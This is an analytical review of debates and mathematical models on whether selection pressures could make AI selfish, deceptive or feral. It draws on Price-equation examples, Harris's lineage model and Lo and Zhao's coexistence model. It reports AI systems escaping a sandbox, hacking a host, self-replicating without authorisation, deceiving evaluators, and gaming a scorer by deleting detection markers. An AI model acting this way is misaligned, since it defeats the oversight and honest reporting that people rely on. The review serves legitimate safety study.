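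They also do not equate domestication with safety, since people bred the American Bully XL for aggression and it sometimes endangers its own owners. They accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended, but point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition and regulation.

Boudry and Friederich are less convincing about an AI that is already selfish and hides it from its selectors. They answer that this scenario assumes the selfishness it should explain, and that it would be Darwinian only if the selfishness built up gradually over many generations. Both points count against Hendrycks's explanation of how AI would become selfish, but they acknowledge that neither point makes such an AI less likely to arise in some other way.

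### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a "breeder" scenario, which corresponds to domestication, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, which corresponds to going feral, selection arises in an open environment without their control.

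In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the paper at length and answers it point by point. The paper gives Tierra as an example of an ecosystem. Tierra was a simulated world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. It produced parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. Tierra shows that selfish replicators can evolve in software without anyone selecting for them, but it ran in a sandbox, and its programs were far simpler than a language model.

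The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents, is harder to classify. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming problems. The agents also become better at modifying agents. Müller's group thinks that such systems are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the two sets of coding problems that largely determine which agents leave offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, but the operators have given up part of the breeder's role because they control only the test and not the changes from parent to offspring.

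The three scientists also dispute the comparison with farm animals. They argue that breeders selected for fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of corn stalks, none of which made the animal or plant harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species only because humans are cleverer. A post by The NESS (2026), a sceptics' group, similarly argues that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

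The history in this argument is incomplete because breeders also selected for controllability. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, mentions docility in cattle and trainability in horses. Boudry argues that ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and he offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for ability for decades, and programs that easily beat grandmasters are as easy to control as ever.

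But a chess program can only choose moves, so no amount of skill would help it escape. Agents that write software and operate computers need the same skills for their ordinary work that they would need to escape. Commenters on a later essay by Boudry raised a 2026 incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that more capable systems can be harder to contain, but it doesn't show that they want to escape or that selection made them want to. Boudry's chess argument is about motives, while the Müller group's argument is mainly about ability, so both could be right.

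### Many selectors, acting at different stages

Müller's group objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model cheaply, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all influence which versions spread. The group thinks this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

Boudry answers that most domestication came from many people following their own preferences, often without a plan. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds this way. He adds that varied preferences should make it harder for one type of AI, such as a selfish one, to take over, just as dog owners' varied preferences led to many kinds of dogs.

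He is right that many selectors with different tastes do not amount to blind selection, but his claim about variety depends on how much the selectors differ. Half the customers for a coding agent might like short explanations and half long ones, while nearly all of them slightly prefer an agent that finishes sooner. If agents finish sooner by skipping checks, the market may divide into terse agents and wordy agents that all skip checks, because the customers agree on speed. This would be Darwin's unconscious selection with many breeders, since customers who each made a reasonable choice between the products on offer would end up with unchecked code that none of them wanted.

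The selectors also act at different stages. Müller's group argue that a developer may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers select for offensive ability. These later choices can bring back traits the developer tried to remove. Suppose a developer releases every obedient candidate but only half of those that will help users evade content filters. If users adopt a released evasive model three times as often as an obedient one, each evasive candidate gets on average 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as much use as each obedient candidate. Evasiveness then spreads even though the developer selects against it. To stop it, the developer would have to reject more than two thirds of the evasive candidates.

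Boudry accepts that selection at later stages can cause serious harm, but attributes the harm to human aims, as with tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. This is fair when a company wants addicted customers, but less accurate when the harm comes from the combined choices of several selectors who each control one stage.

### The exchange in PNAS

Quillette published a version of Boudry's essay in May 2026, and PNAS published a condensed one in July as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. There, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thought the April paper overstated how near it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers judge a system by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic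 failures. They added that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

Testing can miss failures that are rare per use but numerous once a model is widely used. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding no catastrophic failures. A billion uses would produce about a thousand.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. This shows that domestication can succeed without understanding, but not that it is safe. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out poisonous, probably the closest parallel to the failures that worry Müller's group. Mistakes also spread further with AI, because a fault the developer misses is present in every running copy of the model, while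 a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one bad dog. Boudry concedes that selecting opaque systems by their behaviour carries some risk, so the two sides differ here mainly in how much that risk worries them.

They differ more over timing. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study in which language models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say that this ability did not evolve but makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. This is a careful reading of the evidence, because a feral population needs more than the ability to copy itself. It also needs inherited differences that affect how well the copies spread, and somewhere to run for long enough.

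Their April paper also asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a line with a very long history of selection in wild animals, which AI does not have. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases arise, and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His point about history still matters for the forecast, because an escaped model would begin with abilities that people had selected for their own purposes, not with adaptations to life in the wild.

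Boudry nevertheless expects feral AI to appear eventually, through accident or malice. He accepts the argument of Müller's group that incomplete efforts to remove it would favour the versions hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race that neither side wins, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and decades of computer viruses have not caused a catastrophe.

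The record of computer viruses is weaker evidence than Boudry suggests. He and Friederich say themselves that most computer viruses don't mutate, so attackers have to write the improvements. Some do alter their own code, but the record contains little about replicators that improve by selection. Boudry also mentions that early humans wiped out several large animal species, which is an exception to his rule about extinction. He considers this a poor parallel because feral AI would face tame AI and not just slower animals. His optimism therefore depends on the tame systems being at least as capable and as reliable as he hopes.

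The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that precaution has drawbacks too, and cites countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots even though COVID-19 caused far more clots. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they agree on the policy most relevant to feral AI.

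### Whether models have a stake in surviving

Drexler questions whether the selection involved in machine learning would produce a survival drive. In his account, it acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. An animal must stay alive to reproduce, so all its abilities evolved under that condition. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and its score does not depend on whether it will still exist next year. Modern products also combine many models that start and stop as needed, so it may be unclear what would be surviving.

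Drexler's objection is a strong argument against expecting training to create an instinct for self-preservation by default, but it doesn't cover all the selection that acts on AI. Drexler himself writes that people deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, which means people choose among whole systems. Developers do the same when they retire unpopular models. These choices reward popularity rather than efforts to survive, but Drexler's objection doesn't exclude traits that can prolong a model's service without any wish on its part. Hendrycks suggests the example of charming chatbots whose users would be outraged at their deletion.

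He does not rule out survival drives either, and lists several ways self-preserving behaviour could arise, including imitation of the people in the training data, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and economic pressure on AI and companies. He considers such behaviour more manageable than a drive built into everything a system does, because developers and governments can change the conditions that produce it. He worries more about systems that become very good at pleasing people and gradually damage people's judgement and independence, as social media feeds already do when companies tune them for engagement. Like Boudry, he compares AI to domestic animals, but he finds the comparison less comforting.

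Boudry relies on Drexler when he argues that language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth's genes benefit when the false pattern on its wings fools a bird, because they leave more copies. According to Boudry, a deployed model doesn't benefit this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether its deception works. He attributes apparent deception to training on human writing, which leads a model placed in a story about a rogue AI to continue the story.

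Boudry is probably right about a single running copy, but his argument fails for a line of models. If users prefer a model that exaggerates what it has done, its developer earns more and may train the successor on those users' ratings. Successful deception would then increase the model's number of descendants, which is the same feedback that Boudry finds in the moth. Neither the developer, the users nor the model would need to intend this. He argues that in practice the feedback works against deception, because developers who discover it retrain the model to remove it. But developers can retrain only against the deception they discover, so the outcome depends on how often deception earns approval before anyone notices.

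### Separating the words from the facts

Some of these disagreements are about words. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that whether breeding counts as natural selection is a verbal question. Much of the quarrel over "selfish" is also verbal. Müller's group ask whether people were controlling cannabis or it was controlling them when they bred it for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry finds this as unhelpful as saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. But both descriptions predict stronger cannabis, and no observation could favour one over the other. Whether thousands of hobbyists modifying open models are an ecology or a crowd of breeders is likewise a question about words.

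Researchers could test whether competition rewards harmful traits by measuring how often each released model deceives its users or breaks rules, then recording how many users, how much revenue and how many derived models it gains. They would have to compare models of similar ability and price, because a capable model may succeed despite its dishonesty. A positive covariance between dishonesty and these gains over several generations would support Hendrycks, while a negative one would support Boudry and Friederich. A fall in deception alone would not settle the question, because developers might be training deception out of each generation while customers kept rewarding it.

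The claim that selection for ability weakens control needs a different test. Evaluators could test successive generations of models, including some trained specifically for obedience, against the same containment and monitoring. If escapes became more frequent, that would support the view of Müller's group about ability, even if none of the models showed any tendency to escape when left alone. If escapes stayed rare as ability rose, developers would have some evidence that they can select for ability and controllability at once, though only for the situations tested.

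How close AI is to a feral state also depends on measurable quantities. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be of little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If this number is below one, the population dies out; if it is above one, the population grows until it runs short of computers or defenders improve. For the population to evolve as well, its copies would need heritable differences that affect this number. The replication studies that Müller and colleagues cite show that models can copy themselves, but not that the copies would multiply faster than they are removed or improve by selection.

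## Mathematical models in which people allocate computing power

The Price equation can show whether customers or developers had the larger effect on a trait when they push it in opposite directions. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, starts from the same equation to study which AI systems become common in the long run if the systems design their own successors and people control only how much computing power those successors get.

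### How one round of choices changes a trait

Suppose that three models divide the available computing power between them, and people then decide how much to give each model's successor. Let x be a model's share and f its fitness, the factor by which people multiply its computing power. The successor's share is

x′ = x · f / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by share. A model's line gains share only if its fitness is above this average. Doubling every f leaves the shares unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the total supply of computing power grows.

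The three models also have honesty scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Share | Fitness | Honesty score | Successor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.431 |
| L | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.310 |
| M | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.259 |

Average fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16, and average honesty is 0.76. If every successor is exactly as honest as its parent, average honesty falls to about 0.734 after one round, because the least honest line grows fastest. If people made the same choices for ten rounds, M's line would hold 83% of the computing power and average honesty would be 0.54.

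If developers raise every successor's score by 0.05, average honesty ends near 0.784, higher than it began, even though people still give the most extra computing power to the least honest line.

To separate the two effects, write z for a model's score and Δz for the difference between its successor's score and its own. The change in the average is

Δz̄ = Σ x′(z + Δz) − Σ xz = Σ (x′ − x)z + Σ x′Δz

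The share update gives x′ − x = x(f/f̄ − 1), so the first sum equals the covariance of fitness and honesty divided by average fitness. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + Σ x′Δz

The first part is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. In the example, the covariance is −0.0296, so the selection term is −0.0296/1.16, or about −0.026. The transmission term is +0.05, and the two add up to a rise of about 0.024. If successors copy their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change. *The Price equation program* (2018) describes this case.

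In biology, selection often improves a trait while errors in transmission degrade it, according to *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011). In the honesty example, selection reduces honesty while transmission increases it, because the changes between parent and successor are deliberate improvements.

### Measuring an override

These two terms can be used to measure whether directed variation overrides market selection. It does so when the terms have opposite signs and the transmission term is larger in magnitude. Here, developers could have cancelled the effect of selection by adding about 0.026 to every successor's score.

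The transmission term weights each improvement by the successor's share, so an improvement to a shrinking line counts for less. If K's developer alone added 0.05, the transmission term would be about 0.022 and average honesty would still fall. M's developer alone would have to add about 0.10 to stop the fall, because M's successor has only 26% of the computing power.

A developer can also override demand through selection, and comparing the terms will not reveal it. Suppose M's developer retires it without a successor, even though it is growing. M's fitness is then zero, and if the other two models' fitness stays the same, average honesty rises to 0.816. The selection term changes from −0.026 to +0.056, so customers appear to have preferred honest models. To detect the override, a researcher would have to estimate what M's fitness would have been if the developer had followed demand.

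The transmission term can mislead too, because it includes every change between parent and successor, whatever the reason. If a developer makes a successor more honest because business customers insist on it, the change counts as transmission even though market demand caused it. The Price equation is true by definition for any set of figures, so it can measure the changes but can't explain why people made them.

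The equation can also be divided into two terms in other ways. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses one, favoured by the philosopher Samir Okasha, that puts all the effects of fitness into the selection term. That term becomes the covariance between a parent's fitness and its offspring's trait, and the transmission term becomes an average that is not weighted by fitness.

The choice between the two forms can change whether a developer appears to have overridden the market. Suppose M's developer raises its successor's honesty from 0.5 to 0.95 and the other developers change nothing. Average honesty rises by 0.091 under either form. In the standard form, selection contributes −0.026 and transmission +0.116, so the developer has overridden the market's selection against honesty. In Okasha's form, selection contributes +0.001 and transmission +0.090, so the market did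 not select against honesty. The standard form suits this question better, because customers chose among the parents and had not yet seen the successors.

### Programs that design their successors

In Harris's model, AI programs design their own successors, whereas in the honesty example developers decided how each successor would differ from its parent. Each program m designs a successor n with probability Q(n, m), which Harris treats as a mechanical property of the program that people can't control. People control only the fitness function, f, by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. In terms of the Price equation, the programs' designs determine the transmission term, and people control only the selection term. The model fits current AI development poorly, since developers still decide much of what goes into a successor, but it would fit better if AI systems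 took over more of the design work.

In one generation, a program with one unit of computing power and a fitness of 2 leaves successors with two units between them. If it designs one successor with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, the first gets 1.4 units and the second gets 0.6. Harris repeats this calculation for every program in every generation, then divides by the total to get each program's share of computing power.

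The programs form a directed tree in which all descend from one root program, each has a single parent, and no line returns to an earlier design. Biological models usually allow lines to return, because mutations are small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a stable mixture of types. Harris doesn't expect AI programs to do this, because a successor may have little in common with its parent and the number of possible programs that would fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

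Selection alone can't lower average fitness, because people give more computing power to fitter programs. When the trait z is fitness, the selection term becomes Var(f)/f̄, which can't be negative. If every successor is as fit as its parent, average fitness therefore never falls, which is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. For K, L and M, average fitness would then rise from 1.16 to 1.19.

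But programs may design successors that are less fit than themselves, and this can outweigh selection. Harris's simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which the root has a fitness of 1, its successor 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. Each program in turn makes up the whole population, so there are no alternatives to select and average fitness falls toward zero. Harris finds it counterintuitive that an AI would design a worse one, but he points out that a temporary decline may be a necessary step toward later success.

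### Success over many generations

Since a fit program can have unfit descendants, Harris measures long-run success by what he calls the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of computing power at a program, and let Z(t) be the total that its descendants have after t generations. The exponent is

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

This equals the geometric mean of the line's average fitness over the generations, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

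Suppose one line's fitness alternates between 4 and 1, while another's is always 2.2. The first line has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but its geometric mean is only 2, so it multiplies by 4 every two generations while the steady line multiplies by 4.84. If the two start equal and the first line begins with a 4, it leads after one, three, five and seven generations but never again. Someone who compared them after seven generations would therefore pick the line that grows more slowly in the long run. The steady line has 87% of their combined computing power after 20 generations and 99% after 50.

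A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because each descendant's line is part of its own, and it can be higher if other branches do better. For trees in which every program has an exponent, Harris describes a gradual winnowing in which any branch whose exponent is lower than the root's eventually loses its whole share, even if it had many descendants for a while. A branch whose exponent equals the root's can also die out. For example, if one line's fitness is always 1 and another's is t/(t + 1) at generation t, both have an exponent of 1, but the second shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

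In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents that rewrite their own code, producing a family tree of agents. Two earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, chose which agents to modify mainly by the agents' own scores on programming tasks. The correlation between this measure and the best score among an agent's descendants was only 0.27 to 0.44, weighted by the number of tests. When the researchers instead pooled test results from an agent's descendants, excluding the branch that contained the best descendant, the correlation was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other.

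These correlations support Harris's view that immediate fitness is a poor guide, but they have two limitations. The search program selects which agents to modify, and an agent with more descendants has more chances of producing a good one. Each system also produced its own tree of agents, so the figures come from different populations. The final agents differed less than the correlations did. On a set of 60 tasks, the best agent chosen by the new method solved 34, against 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the new method needed less than half the computing time.

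A line's long-run prospects also depend on the conditions it runs under. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) mentions a program that was built to improve other programs and had also improved itself. The improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker language models. An exponent estimated under one set of conditions may therefore be wrong under another.

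### Locked copies and the highest reachable fitness

Harris looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. The weaker of his two conditions, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees that the long-run geometric mean is at least η times f*, the highest reachable fitness. With η = 0.1 and f* = 3, that minimum is only 0.3. Average fitness can also oscillate indefinitely.

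The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and designs only further copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to f* and nearly all the computing power ends up with programs whose fitness is close to f*.

The proof compares growth rates. If η = 0.1 and f* = 3, as before, an unlocked program with a fitness of 3 gives at least a tenth of its descendants' computing power to locked copies, so the unlocked remainder grows at most 2.7-fold per generation. Programs with a fitness of 2.8 or less grow at most 2.8-fold. A locked line with a fitness of 2.9 never deteriorates and outgrows both groups, so locked programs with a fitness above 2.8 take over. The same argument works for any other level below 3, however close.

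The highest reachable fitness covers only designs that the root's descendants can produce, so it may still be low compared with what better designers could achieve. Harris also doesn't estimate how long convergence takes. The result fails without an upper bound on fitness, because a new program can be so fit that it swamps all earlier locked copies, and most of its successors may be useless.

Locking would be difficult to achieve in a market. Locked copies have to keep receiving computing power at the old rate, so storing a retired model's weights isn't enough. Harris also assumes, as Dalla Riva does, that a program's fitness doesn't depend on its rivals, which is rarely true in a market.

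Some experimental systems do something loosely similar by keeping an archive of old versions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), every agent in the archive had some chance of becoming a parent again. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaced its parent. Over five runs of each version, the median test score for predicting which research papers a conference would accept was 0.71 with the archive and 0 without it. On a robotics task, the medians were 0.37 and 0.12.

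The scores without an archive varied widely, and some of the gain in paper review came from learning to give answers in the required format. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that discarding old versions can stop progress. It doesn't test Harris's theorem, because archiving an agent only makes it available for reuse and doesn't keep a growing line of its copies in service.

### When deception adds to fitness

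Even if fitness reaches its maximum, people benefit only if fit programs are useful to them. In Harris's model, fitness only partly predicts a program's usefulness. If the average usefulness at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly, the expected usefulness of the population converges to the average at f*, which could be low. If one program can do unlimited harm, even a vanishing share of bad programs can make the expected result catastrophic.

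He then considers a case in which people's judgment affects fitness and programs can mislead the people who judge them. Each program has a level of capability and a strategy for deception. He shows that both end up making their largest possible contribution to fitness, under these assumptions:

- A program's fitness is the sum of a contribution from capability and a contribution from deception.
- The two traits pass to successors independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor than an honest one, and any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable strategy.
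- Fitness has an upper bound.
- Every program satisfies η-locking.
- People never change the fitness function, and the process continues indefinitely.

Suppose capability can contribute at most 6 to fitness and deception at most 2. Locking drives average fitness toward 8. Capability can't contribute more than 6 on average, so the average contribution of deception must approach 2.

In Harris's result, the reward for deception reaches a maximum, but this doesn't imply that programs will lie as often as possible. If evaluators catch and penalise most lies, the most rewarding strategy may be honesty, or lying only when detection is unlikely.

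The assumption that the two contributions are independent matters more than the assumption that they add. If they multiplied, the fittest program would still combine the greatest capability with the most rewarding deception. But if programs have to spend effort on deceiving evaluators, one that gains 2 from deception might be able to gain only 3 from capability. Its fitness would be 5, and an honest program with a fitness of 6 would outcompete it. Selection would then favour honesty even though deception added to fitness.

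Harris concludes that selecting on the sum makes models less useful to people than they could be. But in his proof, capability still reaches its maximum. People lose only if deception is itself harmful or if it reduces capability, and his assumptions rule out a reduction in capability.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that competing AI agents that modified themselves without constraints drifted toward deception, even where honest strategies remained viable. This supports Harris's assumption that deception adds to success, at least in the environments studied, but a market with repeat customers might reward deception less.

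### Objective criteria instead of human judgment

Harris suggests that people could base programs' reproduction on performance in a well-defined computational task rather than their own judgment. He claims this could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators, because a program would gain no computing power by misleading them. He concedes that it would not eliminate reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure.

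Removing the reward for deception wouldn't eliminate deception, because a trait with no effect on fitness can still spread if a successful line of models happens to have it. People would still have to detect and penalise deception to reduce it.

Reward hacking can also look a lot like deception. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wanted agents to stop claiming that they had used tools when they hadn't. No person judged the results, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that reward hacking led to wider misbehaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning. If that happens generally, even objective tests could spread traits that make AI systems more likely to deceive people.

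An objective criterion can also measure the wrong thing, as egg counts from solitary cages did for the hen breeders. Human evaluators might notice a harmful trait that a test ignores, so developers could let people veto programs that pass the test. But programs that deceived those people would then survive more often, and deception would affect fitness again.

Some things people want from AI have no objective test. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether advice was wise. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes this gap in a project on self-improving AI. The project's experiments use coding and scientific problems with exact answers, although, according to its own summary, such systems must eventually work in sciences where argument, replication or measurement settles what is correct.

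Harris's proposal is most useful where a test closely matches the real goal and cheating is easy to detect. In other cases, it replaces selection of AIs that please evaluators with selection of AIs that exploit tests, and his mathematical model can't show which would do more harm.

### Recombination and strategic response

The tree gives every program one parent, so it excludes recombination, in which a program inherits from several lines. AI developers constantly borrow from one another, and some experimental systems now do so automatically. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent that fails a task can study how an agent from another line attempted it, then rewrite its own code. Agents can also compare their own attempts at several tasks. With both methods, the system raised a model's score on a coding benchmark from 51% to 93% without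 changing the model's weights. The researchers introduced both methods at once, so this gain doesn't show how much borrowing contributed.

Recombination weakens the idea of a lineage exponent. If a struggling line can copy a method from a successful one, its future depends on which other programs exist as well as on its own programs. Harris's winnowing also no longer follows, because a line with poor prospects may recover.

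The model also leaves out strategic behaviour. Programs don't communicate or form coalitions, and they can't design successors in response to what people or rival programs do. A program that knew how people allocated computing power might design successors to suit the current evaluators. People in the model also keep the same fitness function forever, whereas real evaluators would probably change their tests if they discovered that an AI model had deceived them.

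*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) includes evaluators who respond. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a true value and a separate effect on test scores. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. Models with higher scores leave more descendants.

In the simplest version, the final amount of deception depended mostly on how closely test scores tracked true value, and selecting more strictly made little difference. When scores and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs made up 25% of possible beliefs and 35% of beliefs after selection, while no beliefs were deceptive when scores tracked value perfectly.

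Eicher then compared several reforms against a fixed test. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done by itself. Making scores track true value better reduced deception but also lowered scores. Only combining both reforms with random changes to the models' beliefs reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the reforms in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three parts were necessary. The simulated models also can't plan or recognise a test, so the results may be too optimistic about models that can.

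Harris assumes that people keep control of the fitness function even after AI systems take over design. Gong and colleagues consider systems in which the evaluator also changes. If developers revise an automated evaluator using outputs it previously approved, its blind spots may grow with each round. AI systems would then influence both terms of the Price equation. People could still withhold computing power altogether. Harris doesn't model what would make them do so, but Lo and Zhao study AI that depends on human support.

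## Mathematical models in which AI depends on human support

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that AI's dependence on people favors lineages that help people only if people direct support to those lineages in particular and AI cannot recover too easily without people.

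### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao divide time into cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. In each cycle, a copy of a model either helps people or puts all its resources into making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour. Neither behaviour implies an intention. A self-directed copy leaves m copies in the next cycle. Helping uses a fraction c of a copy's resources, so a helpful copy leaves m(1 − c).

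In each cycle, with probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared weights or a power failure hits every AI copy at once. Each copy then leaves only h_A copies through recovery that needs no people, plus another h_H if people restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability s, called the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5 people are equally likely to restore either kind, and at s = 1 they restore every helpful copy and no self-directed ones.

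Suppose a shock hits one cycle in 20, helping uses 10% of resources, and people target support with 90% accuracy. Let m = 1.2, h_H = 1 and h_A = 0.1. After a shock, a self-directed copy leaves 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 copies on average, and a helpful one leaves 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0.

| Share of copies that help | Growth factor in a normal cycle | Growth factor in a shock | Growth over 19 normal cycles and one shock |
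|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.20 | 6.4-fold |
| 26% | 1.17 | 0.41 | 7.9-fold |
| 100% | 1.08 | 1.00 | 4.3-fold |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average growth factor, 1.15 compared with 1.13 for the mixed lineage. But it loses four fifths of its copies in the shock, and because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, the mixed lineage ends up larger. Helping slightly reduces growth in most cycles but prevents a large loss in a few.

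If a fraction f of a lineage's copies help, and r stands for 2s − 1, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p · log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) · log[m(1 − f·c)]

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the share of helpful copies that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the result is negative, no copies help, and if it is above 1, all do. In the example, f* = 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.26. The share of copies that help rises when shocks are more frequent or help takes fewer resources, because both increase p/c. It falls when people mistakenly restore self-directed copies or when a lineage is better able to restore itself.

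The mixture is possible only if copies of one lineage act independently. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, selection in this example would favour the lineage that never helps, because 6.4-fold growth is greater than 4.3-fold. Some independence is plausible because copies with identical weights serve different users, but they also share behavioural tendencies.

Selection would also be slow. If the mixed lineage started at one hundredth the size of the self-directed one, it would need more than 400 cycles on average to catch up, which is over 200 years at two cycles a year.

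### Why shared benefits do not favour helpful lineages

Helpful AI could make people richer and better able to maintain all AI systems. Self-directed lineages would receive the same benefit without helping to produce it, so the benefit would not favour helpful lineages over them.

Suppose people support all copies equally, so s = 0.5. In a shock, every copy in the example leaves 0.6 copies, whether it helps or not. In a normal cycle, a fully helpful lineage grows by a factor of 1.08 and a self-directed one by 1.20. If the two lineages start at the same size, the helpful one is 14% as large as the self-directed one after 19 normal cycles and one shock. If the helpful lineage's help doubled h_H for everyone, both lineages would grow more, but the ratio would still be 14%.

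Targeted support changes the comparison because part of the benefit reaches only the lineage that helped. Lo and Zhao also let people reward copies in normal cycles, not just after a failure. Selection favours full helpfulness if r·B is at least c, where B is the reward and c is the yield lost by helping, both as fractions of a copy's normal yield. With 90% accuracy and a 10% loss, the reward would have to be at least 12.5% of normal yield. The reward then makes up for the lost yield in every cycle, even if shocks are rare.

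### The two limits

When people only restore copies after shocks and offer no other reward, selection favours some help only if targeting accuracy is above

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

This minimum is 0.79 in the example. Even if people restored 75% of helpful copies and only 25% of self-directed ones, selection would still favour giving no help.

The other limit is on AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it. Selection favours some help only while h_A/h_H is below

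h_max = r·p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example the limit is 0.32, so help disappears well before AI can restore itself as well as people can. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the limit would fall to 0.12. Lo and Zhao give a case in which a shock hits one cycle in 50 and helping costs 10%. In that case, even perfect targeting cannot sustain help once AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's.

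An AI lineage could cross this limit by putting some of its resources into backups and automatic repair instead of help. With 90% accuracy, each unit of resources put into helping yields 0.8/0.1 = 8 units of restoration. If a unit put into self-repair yielded more than 8, selection would favour dropping help completely.

AI could also cross the limit just by becoming more common, if people can restore only a fixed number of copies. In the example, the AI population would have to grow slightly more than threefold. This argument applies to repairs that use up hardware or electricity, but not to software repairs, because one patch can fix every copy. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao treat restoration as something that all copies can share.

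Even if selection favours some help, there may be too little for people to survive. If a helpful copy did as much good as a self-directed one did harm, and AI's influence grew without limit, more than half of all copies would have to help, compared with 26% in the example. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of parameters, all with AI that could not restore itself. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of them and enough for people to survive in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal yield raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. Regular rewards therefore seem to matter more than rescue after rare failures. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

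### Why people may stop checking

Targeting support takes time and money, because somebody has to find out which models help. Everyone benefits from the resulting AI, including people who never check. Targeting is therefore a public good, and people have a reason to leave it to others.

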